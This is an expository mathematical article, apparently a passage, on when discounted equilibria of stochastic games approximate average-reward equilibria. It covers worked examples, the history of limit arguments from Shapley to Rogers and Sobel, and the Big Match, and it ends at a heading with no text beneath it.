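# Reducing average-reward stochastic games to discounted ones: the approximation error and the choice of discount factor

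## Stochastic games, long-run averages and discounting

In a stochastic game, several players interact over many rounds while their situation, called the state, changes. In each round, the players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the actions determine what each player earns in that round and the probabilities of the next state. For example, a fishing boat that takes a large catch earns more this year but leaves fewer fish for every boat next year. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015) describe it in *Stochastic games* as the first general dynamic model of a game. Its applications include advertising, pricing, fisheries and game-playing AI, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

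Stochastic games often have no natural end, so a player needs a way to turn an endless stream of payoffs into one number. The player can take the long-run average payoff per round, or discount, so that each round's payoff counts for a little less than the one before. The average suits players who are patient and expect to play for a long time, but it is mathematically awkward. Theorists therefore often solve a discounted game with a very slight discount and use its solution for the average-reward game. Whether that solution also works for the average-reward game depends on the game and on how slight the discount is.

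### The model

A finite stochastic game has $n$ players, a finite set of states, and a finite set of actions for each player in each state. If the players choose the action profile $a$ (one action each) in state $s$, player $i$ receives the payoff $r_i(s,a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. A strategy assigns to each possible history of states and actions a probability distribution over the player's available actions. A strategy is stationary if this distribution depends only on the current state.

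Suppose every player uses a stationary strategy, and write $\pi$ for the whole profile. The players randomise independently, so the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of an action profile is the product of the individual probabilities. The game then reduces to a matrix and one vector per player, which Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, write as

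$$P^\pi(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),\qquad r_i^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r_i(s,a).$$

The matrix $P^\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one round, and $r_i^\pi$ contains player $i$'s expected payoff in each state. Under $\pi$, the states form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Row $s$ of $(P^\pi)^t$ is the distribution of the state $t$ rounds after starting in $s$, so entry $s$ of $(P^\pi)^t r_i^\pi$ is player $i$'s expected payoff in that round.

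A two-player game with two states, Good and Bad, is small enough to solve by hand. In Good each player either restrains or grabs. Each receives 1, and a player who grabs receives 0.5 on top. Play moves from Good to Bad with probability 0.05, plus 0.2 for each player who grabs. Bad pays nothing and offers no choice, and play returns from it to Good with probability 0.05 per round, so a spell in Bad lasts 20 rounds on average. If both players restrain, then with Good listed first

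$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix},\qquad r_1=r_2=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

### The average reward

For a stationary profile the average reward of player $i$ from a start in $s$ is entry $s$ of

$$g_i^\pi=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}P^t r_i=Q\,r_i,\qquad Q=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}P^t .$$

The matrix $Q$ always exists, even when the powers $P^t$ do not converge. Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, gives an example of a chain that alternates between a state paying 1 and a state paying −1. The distribution never converges, but the chain spends half its time in each state, so the average payoff is 0.

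In the Good–Bad game, let $\mu$ be the long-run share of rounds spent in Good, and let $q$ be the probability of leaving Good after a round there. In the long run, play leaves Good as often as it returns, so $\mu q=0.05(1-\mu)$, which gives $\mu=0.05/(0.05+q)$. Each player's average payoff is $\mu$ times that player's payoff in Good.

| Actions in Good | Probability of moving to Bad | Share of rounds in Good | Average payoffs |
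|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.05 | 1/2 | 0.5 each |
| One grabs | 0.25 | 1/6 | 0.25 for the grabber, 1/6 for the other |
| Both grab | 0.45 | 1/10 | 0.15 each |

Restraint averages 0.5 against a partner who restrains and 1/6 against one who grabs, while grabbing averages 0.25 and 0.15 respectively. If the players grab with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the first player's average is $(1+0.5x)/(2+4x+4y)$, which falls as $x$ rises for every value of $y$. Restraint is therefore dominant among stationary strategies under the average criterion. In any single round, though, grabbing earns 0.5 more, so a player who gave the future little weight would grab.

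### The discounted value

Discounting puts a number on that weight. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below one, and each further round of delay multiplies a payoff by $\gamma$ once more. The normalised discounted value is

$$v_{i,\gamma}^\pi=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tP^t r_i=(1-\gamma)(I-\gamma P)^{-1}r_i .$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to one, which puts the discounted value on the same scale as the average. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* explains that a player who receives one dollar in every round then values the stream at one dollar. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of rounds that count. It is 10 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. When both players restrain, the discounted values from both starting states approach the average of 0.5 as $\gamma$ increases. A start in Good is worth 0.763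 at $\gamma=0.9$, 0.546 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.505 at $\gamma=0.999$, and a start in Bad is worth 0.237, 0.454 and 0.495 at the same discount factors.

Notation varies in this literature. In Vrieze and the textbook chapter, the "discount factor" is $\lambda=1-\gamma$, so the limit $\gamma\to1$ becomes $\lambda\to0$. Jin and colleagues omit the normalising factor $1-\gamma$, which makes their values, and the gains from a deviation, larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma=0.99$, a gain of 0.01 on the normalised scale is a gain of 1 on theirs.

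An equilibrium is a profile from which no player wants to depart alone. In an ε-equilibrium a player may still want to, but only for a small gain. Under the average criterion, $\pi$ is an ε-equilibrium if for every player $i$, every starting state $s$ and every other strategy $\sigma_i$ of that player

$$g_i^{(\sigma_i,\pi_{-i})}(s)\le g_i^{\pi}(s)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the unchanged strategies of the others. Putting $v_{i,\gamma}$ in place of $g_i$ gives the definition for the discounted game. Jin and colleagues use a weaker condition, in which the starting state is uniformly random. A profile that satisfies it can leave a player a gain of up to ε times the number of states from one particular start.

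An ε-equilibrium can be bad for both players even when ε is small. When both players grab in the Good–Bad game, a player who switches to restraint raises their average reward only from 0.15 to 1/6. Mutual grabbing is therefore an ε-equilibrium for every ε of 1/60 or more, although it gives each player less than a third of the average reward from mutual restraint.

### Why the discounted game is easier

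The discounted value of a state satisfies an equation that looks one round ahead: it is $1-\gamma$ times today's payoff plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of tomorrow's state. In a zero-sum game, where one of two players gains exactly what the other loses, this holds for the value of the game, the amount that the first player can guarantee and the second can hold the first player to. For a vector $w$ of guesses about the value of each state, define

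$$(\Phi w)(s)=\operatorname{val}\Big[(1-\gamma)\,r(s,\cdot)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\cdot)\,w(s')\Big],$$

where val stands for the value of the one-round game inside the brackets. Now take two guesses that differ by at most $d$ in every state. The payoffs in the two one-round games differ by at most $\gamma d$, and so do their values. The map is a contraction: each application shrinks disagreement by the factor $\gamma$. It therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application from any starting guess leads there. Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, proves that this fixed point is the value of the game and that both players have optimal stationary strategies. Without discounting the factor becomes one, and the argument collapses. Adding a constant to every entry of $w$ then adds the same constant to the result, so nothing pins the solution down.

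When payoffs are not zero-sum, the contraction no longer gives an equilibrium, because the game has no single value shared by the players. Sorin's existence proof uses continuity instead. Given a stationary profile, it uses the profile's discounted payoffs as the values of the next states and takes the set of each player's best replies in the resulting one-round games. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a profile that is a best reply to itself. The theorem requires the discounted payoffs to vary continuously with the strategies, which they do because $I-\gamma P$ is invertible for every transition matrix $P$ when $\gamma<1$. Every finite discounted game therefore has an equilibrium in stationary strategies.

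A small change in strategy can make the average reward jump. *Markov Decision Problems* gives an example with a single decision maker who, in the first state, can either stay and receive 5 that round or leave and receive 10 once, then 2 in every later round in a second state. There is no way back to the first state. Suppose the decision maker leaves with probability $x$ in each round. At $x=0$ the average is 5, but for any positive $x$ the decision maker is certain to leave eventually, so the average is 2. The discounted value is continuous in $x$. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 5 for $x=0$, about 4.73 for $x=0.001$ and about 3.53 for $x=0.01$.

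The jump occurs because the recurrent states change. A recurrent set is a group of states that play never leaves once inside and within which it keeps returning to every state; other states are transient. At $x=0$ the first state is a recurrent set by itself, and at any positive $x$ it is transient. Vrieze states a theorem, which he traces to Schweitzer, that rules out such jumps when the recurrent sets do not change. If a sequence of stationary profiles converges, each with the same recurrent sets as the limit, and γ tends to one, then any limit of the discounted payoffs is the average payoff of the limiting profile.

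### Why stationary deviations are enough

The definition of ε-equilibrium quantifies over all strategies, including ones that depend on the whole history in complicated ways, so checking it directly would be nearly impossible. The problem is simpler when the opponents play stationary strategies, because the remaining player can then treat them as part of the environment. That player faces a Markov decision process (MDP), a stochastic game with one player, in which the payoffs and transition probabilities are averages over the opponents' random choices.

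Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, proves that in a finite MDP some pure stationary strategy, one that prescribes a single action in each state, is optimal among all strategies. For the discounted criterion, let $w$ be the fixed point of the one-player version of the value equation. After any history ending in state $s$, and for any action, $1-\gamma$ times the payoff plus $\gamma$ times the expected $w$ of the next state is at most $w(s)$. Multiplying the inequality for round $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and summing over all rounds cancels every $w$ term except the one for the starting state, so no strategy, even one that uses the history, earns more than $w$ of the starting state. A stationary strategy that picks a maximising action in each state earns exactly this amount, because it makes all the inequalities equalities.

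The average criterion takes more care, since a general strategy may have no long-run average. In one of Neyman's examples, a fair coin picks the state each round, and the player can choose a payoff of 1 or 0. The player alternates between ever longer blocks of ones and zeros, and an early coin toss decides which kind comes first. The expected average over many rounds approaches 1/2, but on each path the running average swings so widely that its lower limit is 0. This ambiguity does not help a player who deviates. Neyman shows that, for some constant $C$, no strategy earns more than $g^*+C/k$ per round over $k$ rounds, where $g^*$ is the best average available to a pure stationary strategy. A pure stationary strategy that attains $g^*$ also does at least as well as any rival, even when the rival is credited with the upper limit of its running averages.

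Checking each player's finitely many pure stationary strategies is therefore enough to test whether a stationary profile is an ε-equilibrium under either criterion. Each player has two such strategies in the Good–Bad game, so the comparison in the table shows that mutual restraint is an average-reward equilibrium, even against history-dependent deviations.

### Mixing time, unichain games, bias and span

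How well a discounted value approximates an average depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting play. One measure of this is the mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$, the number of rounds after which, under every stationary profile and from every start, the distribution of the state is within 1/2 of its long-run limit, measured by the sum of the absolute differences in probability. When both players restrain in the Good–Bad game, the distance from the limit (1/2, 1/2) after $t$ rounds, starting from Good, is $0.9^t$, which is 0.53 after six rounds and 0.48 after seven. No other profile takes longer than seven rounds, so the game's mixing time is 7. Vrieze's back-and-forth chain never mixes, because its distance from (1/2, 1/2) stays at 1.

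A game is unichain if every stationary profile leads to a single recurrent set. For example, a chain that moves from A to B with probability 0.1 and then stays in B has one recurrent set, B, and A is transient. If the chain instead stays in A when it starts there, there are two recurrent sets, and the long-run average can depend on the starting state. The Good–Bad game is unichain because play can always move in both directions. The stay-or-leave problem is not, because always staying creates a second recurrent set. Its mixing time is also infinite, because the number of rounds play needs to come within 1/2 of its limit grows without bound as $x$ shrinks. With $x=0.001$, it takes 1,386 rounds.

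Bias measures the starting state in units of payoff. The bias $h(s)$ is the total head start that a start in $s$ gives over the long-run average. With $Q$ as above, it is

$$h=Hr,\qquad H=(I-P+Q)^{-1}-Q,$$

and $H$ equals the sum of $P^t-Q$ over all $t$ whenever that sum converges. The span is the largest bias minus the smallest. When both players restrain, the expected payoff $t$ rounds after a start in Good exceeds the average by $0.5\times0.9^t$. These surpluses add up to 5, and a start in Bad costs as much, so the span is 10. The back-and-forth chain has biases of 1/2 and −1/2, hence a span of only 1, although it never mixes. As γ tends to one, the normalised discounted value of a fixed profile differs from its average by about $(1-\gamma)h$; a useful error bound has to hold for all relevant profiles at once.

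Such bounds also depend on two other quantities, the half-range and the diameter. The half-range $M$, which is 0.75 here, is half the difference between the largest and smallest one-round payoffs. The diameter bounds the expected time a player needs to get from any state to any other, whatever the opponents do. It is 20 in the Good–Bad game because getting from Bad to Good takes 20 rounds on average, while a player who grabs gets from Good to Bad in at most four rounds on average.

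### Two separate questions

Replacing an average-reward game with a discounted one raises two separate questions. Does the discounted value approximate the average value? And do strategies that form an exact or approximate equilibrium of the discounted game remain good under the average reward?

In the stay-or-leave problem, a strategy can be nearly optimal under discounting but far from optimal on average. At $\gamma=0.99$, the best strategy is to stay for ever, which gives a discounted value of 5. The best average is also 5, so the discounted value approximates it without error. But leaving with probability 0.001 per round gives a discounted value of 4.73, only 0.27 below the optimum, and an average of 2. Raising $\gamma$ does not solve this, because for every $\gamma$ below one there is a positive leaving probability small enough that the discounted loss is negligible while the average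 loss remains 3.

Some applications need only the value of the game. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) computes the long-run average value to within a given error ε by constructing a discount factor for which the discounted value is within ε/4 of the average value, and then approximating the discounted value. Such a factor always exists in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions, because the discounted values converge to the long-run average value as γ tends to one. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) restates this convergence result of Bewley and Kohlberg.

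There is no comparable guarantee for strategies. Sorin remarks in *Classification and Basic Tools* that game theorists concentrate on the limits of values because limits of optimal strategies often fail to be optimal. With general payoffs, even the set of all equilibrium payoffs can fail to converge as γ tends to one. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) gives the first examples of this, and proves that in two-player games the set of payoffs from stationary discounted equilibria always converges.

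Positive results on strategies use stronger assumptions. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) studies players who guard against the worst case within a range of possible transition probabilities. In this setting, a limit of discounted equilibria is an average-reward equilibrium, and for γ close enough to one, every ε-equilibrium of the discounted game is an average-reward equilibrium up to a constant multiple of ε. The proof relies on uniform convergence, meaning that a single γ brings the discounted payoff close to the average for all stationary profiles. The stay-or-leave problem lacks this property because the required γ moves towards one as the leaving probability $x$ shrinks.

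## Letting the discount factor tend to one, 1953–1971

The oldest way to link the discounted game to the average-reward game is to take an equilibrium of the discounted game for each discount factor γ, let γ tend to one, and show that the strategies approach an equilibrium of the average-reward game. Most parts of this limit argument appeared between 1953 and 1971, and later papers sometimes credit them to the wrong people.

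### From games that stop to games that do not

In Shapley's two-player zero-sum games of 1953, play has a positive probability of stopping at every step, and the games have a value and optimal stationary strategies, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game* explains. Payoffs are added up over the rounds. If play stops with probability at least $s$ in each round and no payoff exceeds $B$ in size, the expected total is at most $B+(1-s)B+(1-s)^2B+\dots=B/s$, a bound given in the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games*. Discounting is the special case in which play stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after every round, because play reaches round $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$. This is why Rogers (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games*, could describe Shapley's payoffs as discounted totals, while Hoffman and Karp (1966), in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, described the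 same games as ones that terminate.

In 1957 Gillette removed the stopping probability and used the average payoff instead. Rogers credits Gillette with two results on zero-sum games. The first is that if every pair of stationary strategies makes the chain irreducible (all states form one recurrent set), the game has a value and both players can achieve it with stationary strategies. The second is that they may be unable to do so without that assumption, which Gillette showed with a three-state example now known as the Big Match. Gillette also studied games of perfect information, in which only one player has a choice in each state, but the proof for these games was wrong. *On the existence of discounted and average return equilibrium policies* (Federgruen, Vrieze and Wanrooy, 1975) attributes the error to an incorrect extension of the Hardy–Littlewood theorem, which relates discounted sums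 to averages. Liggett and Lippman pointed out the error and repaired the proof in 1969.

Two 1964 papers, printed consecutively in the same journal, extended discounted stochastic games beyond the two-player zero-sum case. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, gave each of $n$ players their own discount factor and combined Shapley's contraction with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a stationary equilibrium exists. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, kept Shapley's stopping probabilities and allowed infinitely many actions. Takahashi cites Fink and calls the two proofs closely related, so the results were not fully independent.

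Hoffman and Karp returned to zero-sum games that never end and gave an algorithm for solving them. Federgruen (1980), in *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games*, notes that the algorithm converges to an equilibrium if every pair of pure stationary strategies produces a single recurrent set and no transient states. Rogers then proved that average-reward equilibria exist for general payoffs, and weakened irreducibility to the unichain condition, which permits transient states. Sobel (1971), in *Noncooperative Stochastic Games*, reached nearly the same results before learning of Rogers's work, using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem where Rogers had used Kakutani's. Sobel's proof has a gap because the map it uses with Brouwer's theorem can be discontinuous, but Federgruen and colleagues found that a small change to the map repairs the proof of the average-reward result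 for unichain games.

Parthasarathy (1973), in *Discounted, Positive, and Noncooperative Stochastic Games*, calls Rogers and Sobel the first to consider noncooperative stochastic games. This is wrong for discounted games, which Fink and Takahashi had considered five years before Rogers. Rogers found the average-reward equilibrium by using average-reward best replies from the start, not by letting γ tend to one. Federgruen and colleagues give the limit argument for any number of players in their 1975 report, and trace the technique to Taylor's 1965 work on problems with a single decision maker.

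### The limit for a fixed profile

The simplest case has no strategic element. Fix a stationary profile with transition matrix $P$ and payoff vector $r$, and let $A_N=\frac1N\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}P^tr$ be the expected average payoff over the first $N$ rounds. The average reward $g$ is the limit of $A_N$. The normalised discounted value turns out to be a weighted mean of these finite averages:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tP^tr=\sum_{N=1}^{\infty}w_N A_N,\qquad w_N=(1-\gamma)^2N\gamma^{N-1}.$$

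The identity holds because the coefficients of $P^tr$ on the two sides are equal. On the right, $P^tr$ appears in every average with $N>t$, and its coefficients add up to $(1-\gamma)^2(\gamma^t+\gamma^{t+1}+\dots)=(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, as on the left. The weights $w_N$ are positive and sum to one. The first $K$ of them sum to $1-\gamma^K(1+K(1-\gamma))$, which tends to zero as γ tends to one, for any fixed $K$. Averages over ten rounds or fewer have 30 per cent of the weight at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.5 per cent at $\gamma=0.99$.

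There is a $K$ such that $A_N$ is within ε of $g$ for all $N>K$. As γ tends to one, the total weight on the earlier averages tends to zero, so the discounted value is within 2ε of $g$ once γ is close enough to one. Since ε was arbitrary, the discounted value tends to the average reward. This holds even if the chain has several recurrent sets or alternates forever between two states.

However, $K$ depends on the profile. In the stay-or-leave problem, it grows without bound as the leaving probability shrinks. If the profile changes with γ, $K$ may grow as fast as the effective horizon, in which case the argument fails.

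### When the profile changes with the discount factor

Discounted equilibria do generally change with γ, so the limit argument needs a result about sequences. Let $\gamma_n$ tend to one, let the stationary profiles $\pi_n$ converge to $\pi$, and suppose that a player's discounted payoffs converge to a vector $v$. Vrieze's limit theorem describes $v$ in terms of the recurrent sets of the limiting profile $\pi$. If $g_\ell$ is the player's average payoff on recurrent set $\ell$, then

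$$v(s)=\sum_\ell \xi_{s\ell}\,g_\ell,\qquad \xi_{s\ell}\ge0,\qquad \sum_\ell\xi_{s\ell}=1 .$$

The proof is short. Let $P_n$ and $r_n$ belong to $\pi_n$, let $P$ and $r$ belong to $\pi$, and define

$$D_n=(1-\gamma_n)(I-\gamma_nP_n)^{-1}.$$

Row $s$ of $D_n$ contains the discounted share of rounds that play spends in each state after a start in $s$. Its entries are therefore nonnegative and sum to one, and the discounted payoffs are $D_nr_n$. By definition,

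$$D_n(I-\gamma_nP_n)=(1-\gamma_n)I .$$

All entries of $D_n$ lie between 0 and 1, so some subsequence converges to a matrix $D$. The right-hand side vanishes in the limit, so $D=DP$. Each row of $D$ is therefore an invariant distribution of the limiting chain, meaning that another round of play does not change it. Every invariant distribution is a mixture of the long-run distributions on the separate recurrent sets, with no weight on transient states. Multiplying each row by $r$ gives the mixture of averages in the theorem.

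Vrieze's own proof contains a mistaken inference, that the whole sequence $D_n$ converges because the payoffs do. If two recurrent sets give the same payoff, their shares can keep changing while the payoffs stay the same. The proof needs only a convergent subsequence, so the theorem still holds. It also holds for any number of players, because $D_n$ depends only on the transition probabilities.

What the theorem leaves open is the weights, and the limiting profile does not determine them. In the stay-or-leave problem, a decision maker who leaves with probability $x$ spends a discounted share $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma+\gamma x)$ of the rounds in the first state. Let $x=c(1-\gamma)$, so that the expected time until leaving grows in proportion to the effective horizon. As γ tends to one, the share tends to $1/(1+c)$ and the discounted value to

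$$\frac{5+2c}{1+c}.$$

This limit is 3.5 for $c=1$ and 2.5 for $c=5$. It is 5 if $x$ shrinks faster than $1-\gamma$, and 2 if $x$ shrinks more slowly. In every case, though, the limiting strategy is to stay for ever, which gives an average of 5.

### Why one recurrent set is enough

If the limiting chain has a single recurrent set, it has a single invariant distribution $q$. Every row of $D$ then equals $q$, whichever subsequence produced $D$, so the discounted payoffs converge to $q\,r$, the average reward of the limiting profile.

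The unichain argument covers cases where the recurrent set changes in the limit, which Schweitzer's theorem excludes by assuming that recurrent sets stay the same. Suppose that play moves from state A to state B with probability 0.1 and back with probability $x$. Both states are recurrent for every positive $x$, but at $x=0$ play never leaves B, so A becomes transient. The long-run share of rounds in B is $0.1/(0.1+x)$, which rises smoothly to one as $x$ falls to zero.

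### From discounted equilibria to an average-reward equilibrium

Let $\gamma_n$ be a sequence of discount factors that tends to one. By Fink's theorem, a unichain game with discount factor $\gamma_n$ has a stationary equilibrium $\pi_n$. A stationary profile is a finite list of probabilities, so the set of all such profiles is closed and bounded, and some subsequence of the $\pi_n$ converges to a stationary profile $\pi$. We keep only that subsequence.

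Now fix a player $i$, a starting state $s$ and a stationary strategy $\sigma_i$ to which the player might switch. Because $\pi_n$ is a discounted equilibrium, the switch brings no gain:

$$v_{i,\gamma_n}^{(\sigma_i,\pi_{n,-i})}(s)\le v_{i,\gamma_n}^{\pi_n}(s).$$

On the right the profiles converge to $\pi$. On the left the deviation $\sigma_i$ stays fixed while the other players' strategies converge, so the profiles converge to $(\sigma_i,\pi_{-i})$. Both limits have a single recurrent set, because in a unichain game every stationary profile does. The limit theorem therefore applies to each side, and weak inequalities survive limits:

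$$g_i^{(\sigma_i,\pi_{-i})}(s)\le g_i^{\pi}(s).$$

This holds for every player, starting state and stationary deviation. No history-dependent strategy does better against stationary opponents than the best stationary one, so $\pi$ is an average-reward equilibrium against all deviations. Every finite unichain game therefore has a stationary average-reward equilibrium, and every limit of discounted equilibria is such an equilibrium. Vrieze also gives the zero-sum version, in which limits of discounted optimal strategies are optimal for the average reward.

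The unichain assumption has to cover deviations as well as the equilibrium. If only $\pi$ had a single recurrent set, the right-hand side would still converge to the correct average, but the left-hand side could converge to some other mixture, and the second inequality would not follow. The proof also works with Fink's separate discount factors for each player, provided that they all tend to one, because each inequality contains only one player's factor.

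The limit argument also avoids a difficulty that Rogers had to work around. Kakutani's theorem requires each player's set of best replies to be convex, so any mixture of two best replies must also be a best reply. Average-reward best replies can violate this when there are transient states. Suppose a player in state 1 earns 1 and chooses whether to stay or go to state 2. In state 2 the player chooses to earn either 1 or 0, then returns to state 1. Always staying in state 1 is optimal even if the player's strategy is to choose 0 in state 2, because play never returns to state 2. Always going to state 2 and choosing 1 there is also optimal. But a player who mixes these two strategies equally in each state averages only 5/6.

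Rogers dealt with this by using only the best replies that also meet an optimality condition in the transient states. This smaller set is convex by a theorem of Schweitzer. The limit argument applies Kakutani's theorem only to discounted games. In those games, a bad choice in any possible starting state lowers the payoff from that state, and Rogers had shown that the set of stationary best replies is convex.

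### Games with more than one recurrent set

The argument also works outside unichain games, provided the long-run matrix $Q$ varies continuously with the profile. If $Q_n$ is the long-run matrix of $\pi_n$, then $P_nQ_n=Q_n$, so the definition of $D_n$ gives $D_nQ_n=Q_n$. By continuity, $Q_n$ converges to the matrix $Q$ of the limiting profile, and therefore $DQ=Q$. But $D=DP$ implies $D=DQ$, so $D=Q$, and the discounted payoffs again tend to the average payoffs of the limiting profile.

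Federgruen and colleagues prove that $Q$ is continuous if the states that can be recurrent fall into fixed groups and every pure stationary profile has exactly one recurrent set in each group. Two copies of the Good–Bad game with no transitions between them satisfy this condition. The stay-or-leave problem violates it because its first state forms a recurrent set by itself under one pure strategy and is transient under the other.

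They also cover games in which each player can get from any state to any other, whatever stationary strategies the opponents use. Here $Q$ may jump, so the proof takes the limit in the value equation rather than in the payoffs. For a discounted equilibrium, let $h_\gamma(s)$ be the difference between a player's values in $s$ and in some reference state $s^*$, divided by $1-\gamma$. With the opponents' strategies held fixed, the player's value equation becomes

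$$v_\gamma(s^*)+h_\gamma(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h_\gamma(s')\Big].$$

The differences $h_\gamma$ stay within fixed bounds as γ tends to one, because a player in a bad state can always travel to a better one in a limited expected time. A subsequence therefore converges, and in the limit

$$g+h(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big].$$

The limiting strategy attains the maximum in every state. Averaging the equation over the long run cancels the $h$ terms and shows that this strategy earns $g$ per round from every starting state. For any other stationary strategy, the equation becomes an inequality, and the same averaging shows that the strategy earns at most $g$.

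Zero-sum games of perfect information need no condition on recurrent sets. Both players have pure optimal strategies in the discounted game, and there are only finitely many pure stationary strategies. The discounted payoff of each pure pair is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so the payoffs of two pairs are equal either for all γ or at only finitely many values of γ. As Federgruen and colleagues show, one pure pair is therefore optimal for every γ sufficiently close to one. Since the strategies no longer change with γ, the proof needs only the limit for a fixed profile.

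### A limit without a rate

The theorem concerns the limit of a sequence of equilibria, but a computation usually produces one equilibrium at one γ. In unichain games, for every positive ε there is a threshold for γ above which every discounted equilibrium is an average-reward ε-equilibrium. The proof is by contradiction. If there were no such threshold, there would be discounted equilibria $\pi_n$, with $\gamma_n$ tending to one, in each of which some player could raise their average reward by more than ε through a pure stationary deviation. There are finitely many players and pure stationary deviations, so the same player and deviation would recur infinitely often. Average rewards vary continuously in a unichain game, so that player could still gain at least ε at a limit of these equilibria. But every such limit is an average-reward equilibrium, so no player can gain by deviating. The proof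 does not show how to compute the threshold.

For zero-sum games in which the average value $v^*$ is the same from every starting state, Vrieze shows that a single γ can suffice. The discounted payoffs of a stationary profile satisfy $(1-\gamma)r=(I-\gamma P)v_\gamma^\pi$, and multiplying by $Q$ gives $Qr=Qv_\gamma^\pi$. The average reward is therefore a long-run average of discounted payoffs. If the second player uses a discounted optimal strategy, none of those payoffs exceeds the discounted value of its state, so the first player's average cannot exceed the largest discounted value. Once γ brings every discounted value within ε of $v^*$, that strategy is also ε-optimal for the average. Vrieze again leaves open how large γ must be.

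In the Good–Bad game, mutual restraint is a discounted equilibrium when $\gamma$ is at least 10/13 (about 0.77), and mutual grabbing is one when $\gamma$ is at most 10/11 (about 0.91). At $\gamma=0.85$ a computation could return either, although a player under mutual grabbing can raise their average reward by 1/60 by deviating. Above 10/11, only mutual restraint remains an equilibrium.

These thresholds depend on how fast the state changes. If every probability of moving between Good and Bad is a hundred times smaller, the shares of time in each state and all the average payoffs stay the same, but the upper threshold rises to 1000/1001. At $\gamma=0.99$, mutual grabbing is then the only stationary discounted equilibrium, even though restraint is dominant under the average criterion. The limit theorem applies equally to the fast and slow games. Explicit error bounds that distinguish between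 them by their mixing times date from 2021–2022.

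## Games in which discounting misleads, 1968–1986

The limit argument for strategies fails in the Big Match, a three-state zero-sum game that Gillette introduced in 1957. Its discounted value equals its long-run average value at every discount factor, but one player's discounted optimal strategy is useless for the long-run average. Blackwell and Ferguson found a good way to play for the long-run average in 1968, and their idea later led to a proof that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has an average value.

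### The Big Match

In each round player 1 either stops or continues, and player 2 plays Left or Right. The payoffs to player 1 are as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |
| Continue | 0, and play goes on | 1, and play goes on |

Stopping takes play to an absorbing state, which it never leaves. Player 1 wants to stop in a round where player 2 plays Left and to continue in any round where player 2 plays Right.

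Let $v$ be the normalised discounted value before player 1 has stopped. The value equation is

$$v=\operatorname{val}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ \gamma v&1-\gamma+\gamma v\end{pmatrix}.$$

Try $v=1/2$. If player 2 tosses a fair coin, stopping and continuing both give player 1 an expected 1/2. If player 1 stops with probability $x$, the expected payoff is $x+(1-x)\gamma/2$ against Left and $(1-x)(1-\gamma/2)$ against Right. The two are equal when $x=(1-x)(1-\gamma)$, that is, when

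$$x=\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma},$$

and both are then 1/2. The discounted value is therefore 1/2 for every γ. At $\gamma=0.99$ player 1 stops with probability 1/101 in each round.

Now suppose player 1 uses a stationary strategy under the average criterion. If the stopping probability is positive, player 2 can always play Right. Player 1 is then certain to stop eventually, and earns 0 from that round on. If the stopping probability is zero, player 2 can always play Left, and player 1 earns 0 in every round. Every stationary strategy of player 1 therefore guarantees an average of 0. Blackwell and Ferguson proved that the average value is 1/2, so the discounted value has no error, but the discounted optimal strategy guarantees 1/2 less than the average value.

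The same strategy can be worth 1/2 under discounting and 0 under the long-run average because the two criteria weight the rounds before player 1 stops differently. Against a player 2 who always plays Right, player 1 earns 1 in each of these rounds. At $\gamma=0.99$ there are 100 of them on average, and they account for half of the total discounted weight. With a larger γ, player 1 takes longer to stop on average, so the number of these rounds grows with the effective horizon and they still account for half the weight. The long-run average gives no weight to any finite number of rounds. As γ tends to one, the strategy tends to never stopping, which also guarantees only 0.

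If both players use their discounted optimal strategies, player 1 gets an average reward of 1/2, but player 2 can reduce this to 0 by switching to Right. These strategies are therefore not an average-reward ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/2, whatever the discount factor.

Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin in every round, whether or not player 1 ever stops. The coin toss is optimal at every γ, and Vrieze notes that a stationary strategy that is optimal for all γ close enough to one is also optimal for the average. The proof only requires that the discounted payoff of a fixed stationary profile converge to its average payoff as γ approaches one. Player 1 has no such strategy because the optimal stopping probability changes with γ.

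Vrieze's result for games with the same average value from every starting state does not apply to the Big Match either, because its three states have values 1/2, 1 and 0. Player 2 can bring play to the state worth 0 and keep it there. The loss can be larger than in the Big Match, as in a four-state game that Vrieze gives and attributes to Thuijsman. Two of its states have an average value of 1, but every stationary strategy of player 1 guarantees only 0 from either of them.

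### A stopping rule that uses the past

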